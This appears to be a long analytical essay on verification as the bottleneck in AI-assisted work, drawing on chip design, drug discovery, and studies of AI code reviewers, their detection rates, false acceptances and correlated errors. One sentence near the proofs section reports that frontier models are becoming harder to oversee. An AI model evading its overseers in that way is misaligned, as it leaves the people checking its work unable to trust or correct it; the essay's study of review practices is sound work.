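The jenny's wooden clasp replaced a skill that took hand spinners years to learn. Weavers did not need that skill to judge yarn, so they could still check it after the hand spinners were gone. But reviewers of code, contracts and analyses mostly learned to recognise mistakes by making and correcting their own. If AI takes over the routine work, the next generation of reviewers may never get that practice.

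Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Juniors who work beside an expert see which details the expert pays attention to and which she ignores, and they also meet the odd cases that textbooks leave out. In the model, experience grows with routine work and deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate. It eventually settles at

S = (routine work + practice)/rate of fading.

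Suppose an engineer gains one unit of experience a year from routine work and loses a tenth of her total experience each year. Her experience settles at 10 units. If AI takes over 60% of the work and she does no extra practice, it eventually settles at 4, and checking costs two and a half times as much as before. But after five years, her experience has fallen only to about 7.6, and checking costs about 31% more. If the argument is right, most of the damage would not yet appear in data from 2026.

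The conclusion also depends on pay. The core model keeps the wage fixed, so a less experienced checker, who takes longer, costs more per check. In a later extension, Catalini and colleagues suppose that pay rises faster than experience. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Under that assumption, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper in the model, contrary to what the missing junior loop predicts. The equation also treats experience only as speed, and leaves out the mistakes that an inexperienced checker would miss no matter how much was spent on the check.

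The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly replaced people's work, and employment was stable or growing where AI mainly assisted them. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But according to a Head Topics article from November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people in Canada were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI.

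Fewer junior jobs may not mean worse reviewers in the future, because fewer trainees might each get better training and some young people will learn the same skills elsewhere. Matt Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues also cite, is more relevant than job numbers because it looked at how people learned. Surgical trainees got less practice when the robot changed how operations worked, and some resorted to what he called "shadow learning" to acquire the skills they needed.

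Experienced engineers may also understand AI-generated code less well than their colleagues' code. In the survey that Kerner reports, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey measured confidence, which may be a poor guide to ability. A better test would have reviewers look for faults planted in code, and compare those who learned to program before AI tools with those who learned later but had spent the same number of years in the job.

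The best reply to the apprenticeship argument is that people can practise on purpose. In the example above, the engineer would keep all her experience if she replaced the lost 0.6 units of work with practice of equal value. A company could give trainees old pull requests that later caused outages and ask them to find the fault. Catalini and colleagues are hopeful about using AI simulations for such practice, but they think simulations can only bring people up to the current limits of knowledge, because AI could automate any task that someone could simulate perfectly. Even so, an imperfect simulation might teach a trainee a great deal. The practical obstacle is that juniors' useful work used to cover the cost of their training, whereas an employer that pays for practice may lose the trained reviewer to a competitor.

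If nobody pays, the prediction changes. Companies would find it harder to do what cotton manufacturers did with hand weavers and relieve the bottleneck by hiring, so they would have a stronger reason to look for an invention. But inventors would have fewer experts to tell them whether an invention worked.

### Who answers for the result

Once a machine could make good yarn, nobody needed a spinner to vouch for it. But checking is often meant to establish who will answer for mistakes, as well as to find them. A licensed engineer may have to sign the drawings for a building, and a doctor may have to sign a prescription. Lawyers have to answer for their filings even when AI invented the citations. So if a rule still required a qualified person to read the work and sign it, the bottleneck could stay where it was even if an AI reviewer found more faults than any person.

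But a required signature does not necessarily limit output, because a manager can sign hundreds of documents a day without reading them. Ronacher imagines machines that turn customers' complaints into fixes and review each other's work, with people to "rubber stamp" the results in the morning. The signature slows the work only if the signer faces a real penalty for signing without reading. When that penalty is severe, the signer will read slowly and may refuse to sign.

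A company could also take responsibility for the work without having anyone read each piece. Suppose one change in 500 causes a loss of £20,000. That averages £40 a change, so if each review cost £100, the company would save money by skipping the review and compensating customers who suffer a loss. If each failure caused a loss of £100,000, the average would be £200 a change and the review would be worth paying for. This resembles Ronacher's comparison with the cloth factory.

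Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell this kind of guarantee along with the work of their AI agents. To do so, a company would need enough money to pay for failures and good enough records to estimate how often they happen. Somebody has to check at least some of the work to produce those records. A guarantee also works better for harms that a company can put right or an insurer can compensate, such as faulty cloth or a lost sale, than for a death caused by the wrong drug.

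Law and custom can change, and Ronacher expects society to find ways of making someone responsible for what companies release. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini advises organisations to take responsibility for outcomes, and individuals to move towards directing AI and answering for what it does. The timing of any change depends on courts, regulators and insurers as well as inventors, so a prediction based only on when AI will be able to review well could be years early about the bottleneck, even if it is right about the technology.

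### The same AI for both stages

Spinning and weaving needed different machines, such as the jenny for spinning and the flying shuttle for weaving. A steam engine could drive machines for either job, but someone had to invent each machine first. An AI model that writes code can review code on the same day. If it does both well, the review bottleneck could end in months rather than the decades that inventors spent on the power loom.

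Companies have been quick to try automating code review. At the company with the "2x" mandate, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, even though an agent may miss the same faults in review that it missed when writing the code.

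Widespread use of AI for review has not removed the difficulty, though. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers. 82% had used AI for review, and 80% of those used it at least half the time. None of the survey's four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less trouble handling the volume of reviews, or with a perceived improvement since AI began writing code.

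AI review may still help despite this result. Interviews for the study suggested that developers turned to it because they had too many pull requests. If it reduced the busiest reviewers' difficulty to the average level, a survey would find no link between using AI review and having less trouble. But only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so lack of adoption cannot explain why the volume is still a problem.

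Part of the reason may be that AI reviewers also produce work for people to check. One developer in the study described verifying an AI comment by looking at the code it was attached to. AI review saves a person time only when it lets them skip some reading. If they still read the whole change and then read the AI's comments too, the review takes longer, although it may be better.

The figures from the "2x" company show how much review capacity depends on people reading less. When the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, the same number of human reviews could be enough for 31% more pull requests. For twice as many, the share would have had to fall to about 45%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, which cut the wait for many of them, but the wait for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier length.

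Reviewers may be helping AI become as good at checking work as they are. Each time an expert corrects an AI's work, the correction can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", because experts who correct AI make their own skills easier to automate. An AI reviewer would help a company with a long review queue, at least until the company needed people who could judge the AI's reviews.

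The generality of AI also affects who will invest in new checking tools. Someone who built a better loom in 1800 did not have to worry that the next spinning mule would also weave. But a small company that spends three years on a specialised review tool may find that a new general model does the same job at little extra cost. That possibility makes the specialised tool a riskier investment, though it also makes the checking bottleneck more likely to ease.

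## Two earlier cases of checking as the bottleneck: chip design and drug discovery

Chip designers and drug researchers could produce new designs and compounds more easily than they could check them decades before software teams had the same problem. Inventors developed a long series of better ways to check chips, and several companies grew large by selling them. In drug discovery, inventors mostly found ways to make and test more candidates, while the tests became little better at predicting which ones would help patients.

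### Chips with more states than anyone can test

Until the 1980s, engineers mostly designed a chip's logic one gate at a time. A gate is a tiny circuit that performs one operation, such as AND. Logic synthesis, which came into commercial use late in that decade, let engineers describe what the circuit should do in something like a programming language, and software worked out the gates. One line of code that multiplies two 32-bit numbers can produce several thousand gates.

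Checking that line is much harder than writing it. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a computer that tested a million pairs a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Most circuits also have memory, so their response depends on what happened earlier. A circuit with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding another bit takes an engineer almost no effort but doubles the number of states.

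Synthesis was only part of the cause. Manufacturers were also fitting about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, and synthesis let engineers use the extra transistors.

Engineers could not test every state, so they needed better ways to choose which ones to test. In constrained random testing, an engineer writes rules that define a legal input, and a program generates millions of inputs that obey them. Software then compares the circuit's responses with those of a simpler model based on the specification, the document that sets out what the chip must do.

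Random tests can repeat easy cases and miss rare ones. If a situation comes up in one test in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will miss it, but less than a 1% chance that 50,000 will. To find these gaps, engineers list the situations they want to test, such as a request arriving when a queue is full, and use coverage measures to record which ones have occurred. These measures don't track situations that nobody listed.

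Hardware emulation made long tests practical. Engineers load the design onto a machine full of reprogrammable chips, which runs it much faster than simulation software. Suppose a chip needs a billion clock cycles to start its operating system. A simulator that runs a thousand cycles a second would take more than 11 days, and an emulator that runs a million would take about 17 minutes.

Formal methods prove a property for every state the circuit can reach, for example that two processors never get permission to write to the same memory at once. Large designs can be too complex for the software to handle, so engineers tend to use it on smaller blocks.

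### Two decades of chip surveys

The longest record of how well all this worked comes from Siemens, which sells verification tools. Mentor Graphics began commissioning regular surveys from the Wilson Research Group in 2007, and Siemens has continued them since buying Mentor in 2017. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), published on Siemens' training site, explains that Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson ran the survey. Siemens benefits if its customers think checking is in crisis, although some of the results are poor publicity for the tools.

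Companies responded to the bottleneck partly by hiring. According to Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2016 survey, the peak number of verification engineers on a project grew by 10.4% a year from 2007, compared with 3.6% for designers. Over nine years, that adds up to about 140% for verification engineers and 40% for designers. *Part 8* on the 2022 survey gives yearly growth since 2007 as 6.2% and 2.7%, which implies that the peak number of verification engineers hardly changed after 2016.

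By 2022 the average chip project had about one verification engineer per designer, and some processor projects had five per designer. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification. On a project with equal numbers of each, verification therefore took up about three quarters of all engineering time at the project's peak.

Yet verification's share of project time stayed fairly steady. It was 55% in 2016. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2018 survey put it at 53%, even though designs had grown, and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* still puts it at roughly half.

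The surveys also cover first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. If it isn't, engineers have to correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run, called a respin. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that the success rate stayed between 30% and 33% for years and concludes that heavy spending on tools and staff did not improve it.

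That understates how much the tools improved, because the chips were getting harder to check. Suppose a chip has 20 blocks, each with an independent 5.8% chance of an undetected fault. The chip then has about a 30% chance of working. A chip with 200 blocks would have the same chance only if the fault rate per block fell to 0.6%. Checking each block would have to become about ten times as effective to keep the success rate level.

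The rate of first-time silicon success then fell sharply. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports 24% and then 14% in successive surveys, and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 5%.

The drop to 14% is hard to interpret. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that the survey switched in 2024 from industry lists to participants found by a sample provider, so earlier and later results are not directly comparable. The report published in 2024 contradicts this, because it describes recruitment from industry lists. The drop from 14% to 5% is more reliable, because Siemens used the same recruitment method both times. But 5% of the 320 chip engineers in the 2026 survey is only 16 people, and unusually many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest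 chips to check.

Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the problem has changed. A chip may fail even when every block matches its specification, because hardware, software and power controls can interact in ways that no team wrote down. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* adds that the fall in first-silicon success is especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Their inexperience could explain part of the fall. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that specification changes accounted for 70% of respins, and that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four of them.

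A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean lower throughput, either. An executive at Cadence, another maker of design tools, described companies going from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. If such a company's success rate fell from 30% to 14%, its successful first versions would rise from one every five years to about three. It might reasonably accept more respins in return for more chips.

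AI has not yet reversed the decline. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly.

### More candidates and fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies sped up the early stages of their work much more than chip designers did. In combinatorial chemistry, chemists make large sets of molecules by joining standard parts in every combination. With 100 versions of each of three parts, they can make a million molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots test such sets against a protein involved in a disease. The number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of screening them later fell about tenfold.

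New drugs became more expensive to develop. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law for computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts the fall over sixty years at about a hundredfold. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year, but companies spent far more to get them.

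The decline began about thirty years before combinatorial chemistry, so faster chemistry cannot have started it. The constraint came before the speed-up, just as the yarn shortage came before the flying shuttle. This leaves the question of why such a large speed-up did so little to relieve the constraint.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. New drugs had to improve on an ever better stock of old ones, the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies tended to add staff and money without much evidence that it helped. They also put too much faith in molecular research and mass screening.

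### What a better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, developed the last of these ideas into a mathematical model. It centres on predictive validity, which is how well a test forecasts the outcome that matters. In drug discovery, a test has high predictive validity if it ranks drug candidates in the same order as their results in patients would. Scannell and Bosley measure this by the correlation between the candidates' test results and their results in patients, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than chance.

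The model gives every candidate a test score and a true value in patients, both drawn from bell-shaped distributions. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work, and a company takes forward only the top one in 10,000 on a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. In the model, each candidate it takes forward has about a 35% chance of working. If the company screens ten times as many and takes the top one in 100,000, the chance rises to about 46%. If it instead keeps taking the top one in 10,000 but improves the test's correlation to 0.6, the chance rises to about 52%.

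Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined, where an increase of 0.1 in the correlation helped more than a tenfold increase in screening. Many researchers would be unable to measure a difference that small, or would dismiss it as noise.

Several weak tests do not make up for the lack of a good one. In another of their examples, a tenth of candidates are good and a tenth pass each test. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70, because each extra test also rejects some good candidates.

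With four tests in a row, the difference is even larger. If all the correlations are 0.9, a company that starts with 10,000 candidates ends up with about 455 good ones and 45 bad ones. If they are all 0.3, it ends up with about 14 good and 15 bad. The bad ones are expensive because they go on to trials in people. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of drug development costs to failures.

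A second test can even make the selection worse if its results closely match the first test's but don't predict much about how patients will respond. The results may match because both tests share the same error, which is also a risk when an AI agent reviews its own code.

The model shows that falling predictive validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened. Nobody has a record of how well laboratory tests have predicted results in patients since 1950. Scannell and Bosley say that researchers can only make educated guesses even about the tests they use now, because they can't try thousands of drug candidates on people to check how well a test ranked them.

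Their explanation for the supposed fall is that good tests drop out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to look for new ones and have moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. Because a poor test rarely leads to a cure, researchers can go on using it for decades.

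### Other explanations and a partial recovery

A common rival explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument is usually circular, because its proponents judge how easy a drug was to find by how cheaply researchers found it. They also think its proponents underrate how hard the early discoveries were. But Scannell and Bosley's own account is a version of the same idea, in which the easy drugs were the ones for diseases with good tests. Its advantage is that researchers could try to measure how good a test is.

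Stricter rules must also have raised costs. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable. Scannell thinks this may have been very productive, because tests on patients predict results in patients better than tests on mice do. If he is right, tighter regulation and weaker prediction overlap as explanations. The number of approvals is also an imperfect measure of output, because a vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a drug that slightly helps a few thousand.

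The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell credits genetic methods that identify patients whose disease has a simple, often rare cause for which researchers can build a good laboratory test. This fits the idea that prediction was the constraint, but each new drug now has fewer eligible patients.

Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, studied more than 50,000 drug projects and found that failure rates had fallen at most stages for work begun between 2010 and 2013. The fall was not statistically significant in Phase III, the last and largest trials before approval, and failure rates in clinical trials were still higher than in the 1990s. Cancer research accounted for much of the improvement in the early stages.

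Financial returns have recovered too, but they depend heavily on the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the expected return on research at 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without those drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) estimates that a new drug costs more than $3.5 billion and finds that the industry still faces difficulties despite the recent stabilisation.

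Scannell expected AI to help only modestly in the near term, because the biological data available to train it were poor. IQVIA, a firm that sells data and services to drug companies, has since found evidence of higher success rates at small companies built around AI, but not of faster development across the industry (IQVIA, 2026). If the success rates are higher because AI selects better drug candidates, then it is improving prediction as well as speeding up chemistry. These companies may also have had more success because they chose easier diseases.

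### Why inventors improved the chips' tests

Chip design fits the claim that a bottleneck attracts invention, because engineers needed better ways to check their designs and inventors supplied them for decades. All four conditions for effective invention held: engineers saw the shortage daily, toolmakers could profit by selling the same product to many customers, a tool had plainly worked if it found a real fault, and the technical problems were solvable. But the inventions never removed the bottleneck. Companies used the better tools to attempt harder chips, so checking still takes about half of project time.

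Drug research had a severe and well-known bottleneck, but inventors put much of their effort into a different stage. Scannell argues that this happened because a company can patent a new molecule, while the benefits of a better test spread to its rivals. Once an early trial shows that a new approach to treating a disease works, other companies can design their own molecules to use that approach without paying for the test that led to it.

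Suppose a better test for Alzheimer's drugs would cost £300 million to develop and would be worth £100 million to each of ten companies. The industry would gain £700 million, but a company that paid for the test alone would lose £200 million. It would do better to make more molecules and rely on the existing tests. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials. They had selected these drugs with laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

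Some inventors are developing new ways to test drugs, including organs-on-chips (small devices that keep human cells in conditions like those inside an organ) and computer models of individual patients. But it takes far longer to find out whether such a test works than whether a tool for checking chip designs does. An engineer can plant a fault in a design and see within hours whether the tool catches it, but a researcher with a new test for Alzheimer's drugs may have to wait years for results in patients, and will get them only for the few candidates that reach a trial.

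Better drugs could shorten that wait. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Amodei has a point about trial size, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. But if a decline takes three years, a one-year trial cannot show that a drug prevents it.

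Two industries are too few to establish a general rule, especially since both were chosen because checking was already known to be difficult in them. They also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. Chip designers had a specification, quick results and toolmakers who could charge for better checks, while drug researchers had none of these to the same degree.

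Comparisons within each industry are more useful because more of the circumstances stay the same. Drug researchers made good progress against bacterial infections, for which they had reliable tests, but much less against Alzheimer's, for which they lacked them, although the same companies could patent molecules for both. Chip engineers kept up for years while most faults violated a written specification, but seem to have fallen behind as more faults came from interactions that nobody had specified. Both comparisons suggest that inventors and engineers do better when they can define a good result in advance and test for it, although harder diseases and more complicated chips could explain some of the difference.

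## Inventions aimed at checking AI-assisted work

In August 2026 CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, raised $143 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, less than a year after its previous round, according to *CodeRabbit Series C* (Dina, 2026). On August 14 SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, in an all-stock deal that valued Anysphere at $60 billion, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

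By these prices, a company known for writing code was worth 40 times as much as one known for checking it. But a company's price reflects the business it has already built as well as what its engineers are working on now, so the gap doesn't show whether effort is moving towards checking. Money spent on general AI models also improves both writing and checking code. It would be better to compare how much investors put into each kind of tool each year, but that would require data on more than a handful of deals.

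Investors have also funded tools that check work before and after the usual code review. Baz, which extended its seed funding to $17 million in June, has moved review to the planning stage, before an agent writes any code (Wheatley (2026), in *Agentic coding startup Baz brings code reviews to the planning stage*). Traversal raised $120 million at a $1 billion valuation in November for agents that diagnose failures in running software (Dina (2026), in *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*). CodeRabbit itself says that AI code review solves only part of the problem, and has launched a broader product for managing changes.

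Use of AI review has grown quickly. Osmani cites GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by its Copilot tool, a tenfold rise in under a year. At least five papers on AI review appeared in October and November 2026. So inventors are working on the bottleneck, though it is less clear that they have turned away from code generation to do so.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer usually receives a proposed change, its description and access to the rest of the code, and writes comments or a verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers on 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects, all of which people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers without telling them it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught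 half of the bugs before the code was merged.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had found 47.7%, so the models have improved much faster than the power loom did.

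People and the best AI reviewer together would have found 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers chose the bugs in a way that set the human share at 50%, although the split was about the same before they chose. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, so the true detection rates could be lower.

On 800 further tasks from two very large private company repositories, the AI reviewers' detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the project, look at other files or run the program, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. Human reviewers were better than AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

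The results were less encouraging in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the best systems found only about a third of 174 known defects. The gap between the two studies is mostly due to which models they tested. GPT-5-mini, an older and cheaper model, was tested in both studies. It found 33.7% of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* and, in the other study, 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

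Pereira and colleagues also judged whether each comment was worth reading. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, did well, with 78% of its comments judged useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Asking engineers whether they liked the comments would not show a team how many defects the tool missed.

### Wrong code accepted and good code rejected

A company that wants AI to approve changes without a person also needs to know how often the AI rejects good code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) had three newer Claude models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set, and 35 as correct. They ran each model at several effort settings, which control how much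 work it does before answering.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

Suppose a company receives 1,000 patches, of which 167 are wrong, about the share that Shen and colleagues expect for Django. At high effort, Opus would stop 91 of the wrong patches and let 76 through. It would also reject about 48 good ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistakes. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. If people still read every patch Opus accepted, they would have 861 to read instead of 1,000, and that saving would shrink once authors resubmitted the rejected ones.

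These patches were harder than average because every one had already passed ordinary tests. Some patches may have been labeled "wrong" too strictly, so the AI may have been right to accept a few of them. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes software for running AI agents. But that software relies on AI review, so poor results did not help them sell it.

Asking an AI reviewer to look harder can produce more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. Yang and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged the reviewer to explore, which raised detection by up to 5.8% at 10% higher cost. But they counted only the bugs the reviewer found, so the prompt may also have increased false alarms without their measuring it.

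Every false alarm takes somebody's time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, in which developers acted on many of the AI's comments but pull requests took longer to close. Both studies used earlier models.

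### Why a second AI may miss the same fault

Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over £50, but the AI-written code also gives it to orders of exactly £50. An AI reviewer built on the same model may interpret the instruction the same way and miss the error. Different models can also make the same mistake, because they are trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base design. Accurate models also shared more of their errors than weak ones. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so unrelated errors would match only a third of the time.

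If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both. If the second misses everything the first missed, 30% get through, the same as with one reviewer. Shen and colleagues saw something close to this when Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time and gave the same verdict on all 20.

Having a different model check AI-produced work may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song worked alone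 and had to discard some records of doubtful origin, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### What reviewers say helps

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of work. The survey also asked what had changed and what else had helped. Kaia Newman, Emerson Murphy-Hill and two colleagues ran it at a large software company in the summer of 2026, after interviewing 24 developers there. They chose most of the interviewees for reviewing more than almost anyone else in their part of the company.

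Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said changes were more often too large, and 49% said authors were more often unable to explain them. One interviewee described asking an author about a strange choice and hearing that the AI had made it and the author had left it in. Review has changed as a result, and 71% said they now focused more on questions such as design and intent.

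Some problems had eased. More respondents said missing explanations in pull request descriptions had become rarer than said they had become more common, which fits with AI writing the descriptions. The interviewees complained about authors who ignored their comments, but the wider survey found that this had become less common. People with the heaviest review loads may see this problem most.

Most respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). Yet those who had used it reported slightly more trouble with volume than those who had not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers had turned to it. If AI saves a tenth of the time on each review while the number of reviews rises by a third, reviewers can be faster and still fall behind. Respondents also had doubts about quality: 54% said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and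 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI and reviewed too little themselves.

Newman and colleagues also asked which other remedies developers had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column divides each remedy's votes by the number of people who knew it, because few people could vote for a rare one.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two | Approximate share of those who knew it |
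|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting | 41% | 27% | 65% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 70% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 50% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 60% |
| Changes must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 35% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 60% |
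| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training and sessions for sharing tools | 12% | 10% | 85% |

The two most popular remedies both require more of the author. Training looks promising in the last column, although anyone who had seen only two remedies had little choice. Adding reviewers or hours got surprisingly little support, given how much companies have relied on it.

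These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people who received the survey answered it. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any remedy caught more faults or saved time.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

Suppose a program has to split a bill of n pence between k people. A test tries one case, such as 99 pence between three people, and checks that each pays 33 pence. A program that drops the remainder passes this test, but if the three people split a bill of 100 pence, it collects only 99.

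A specification describes what must be true of every bill. Here it might say that the shares add up to n and that no two shares differ by more than a penny. A program can meet it by dividing n by k, which gives a whole number q and a remainder r, and charging r people q + 1 pence and everyone else q. The total is then

r(q + 1) + (k − r)q = kq + r = n.

This short proof covers every bill, as long as n is a whole number and there is at least one person to pay. A proof checker like those mathematicians use can confirm that the actual program follows the argument. Chip designers have used formal proof for years, mainly on smaller blocks.

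The specification may still be wrong. If it required only that the shares add up to n, a program that charged the whole bill to the first person would meet it, and the proof would be valid. Even the fuller version doesn't specify who pays the extra pennies, so if the program always starts at the top of the same list, one flatmate will pay a little more every month.

Work by Shen and colleagues gives some idea of how much tests miss and how hard it is to say what a program should do. They found that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the standard ones. They then had an AI judge whether the original request called for what the stricter tests checked. For the 52 patches in their sample that failed a stricter test, its answer was yes for six, no for 32 and unclear for 14. No person repeated this judgment, but it suggests that many disputes over whether code is correct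 are about what somebody asked for.

Proof saves the most reviewing when the specification is much shorter than the program. A reviewer can read a two-line specification for splitting a bill and skip the code, however long it is. Nobody knows how to write such a short specification for a web page that customers should find easy to use. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so more software may become worth proving correct, but a person still has to decide what to prove.

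A proof about a program also does not show how the agent behaved while writing it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Changing the work before review

Companies can also make work easier to check, for AI reviewers as well as people, by keeping each code change small. Yang and colleagues estimate that a reviewer with a 70% chance of finding a bug in an average change has about a 58% chance if the change is one standard deviation longer on a logarithmic scale. But splitting a change into pieces doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and a fault in how the pieces fit together may not show up in any of them.

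When authors supply evidence, reviewers have less to work out for themselves. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed has engineers submit each change with a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. He also asks them to run an AI review first, then repeats it himself to check that they did. This takes the author some time, but the author already knows what the change was supposed to do, which the reviewer would otherwise have to guess. The plan helps less if the AI writes it too and the author never reads it.

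Grading review by risk directs reviewers' time to the changes where a fault would do the most damage. Osmani suggests considering what happens if a change breaks, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. Suppose a team can read only 50 of the 100 changes it receives each week. Ten are risky and would cause an average loss of £2,000 each if nobody read them, and the other 90 would cause an average loss of £50 each. If reading always prevents the loss, choosing 50 at random saves about £12,000, while reading the ten risky ones and 40 others saves £22,000.

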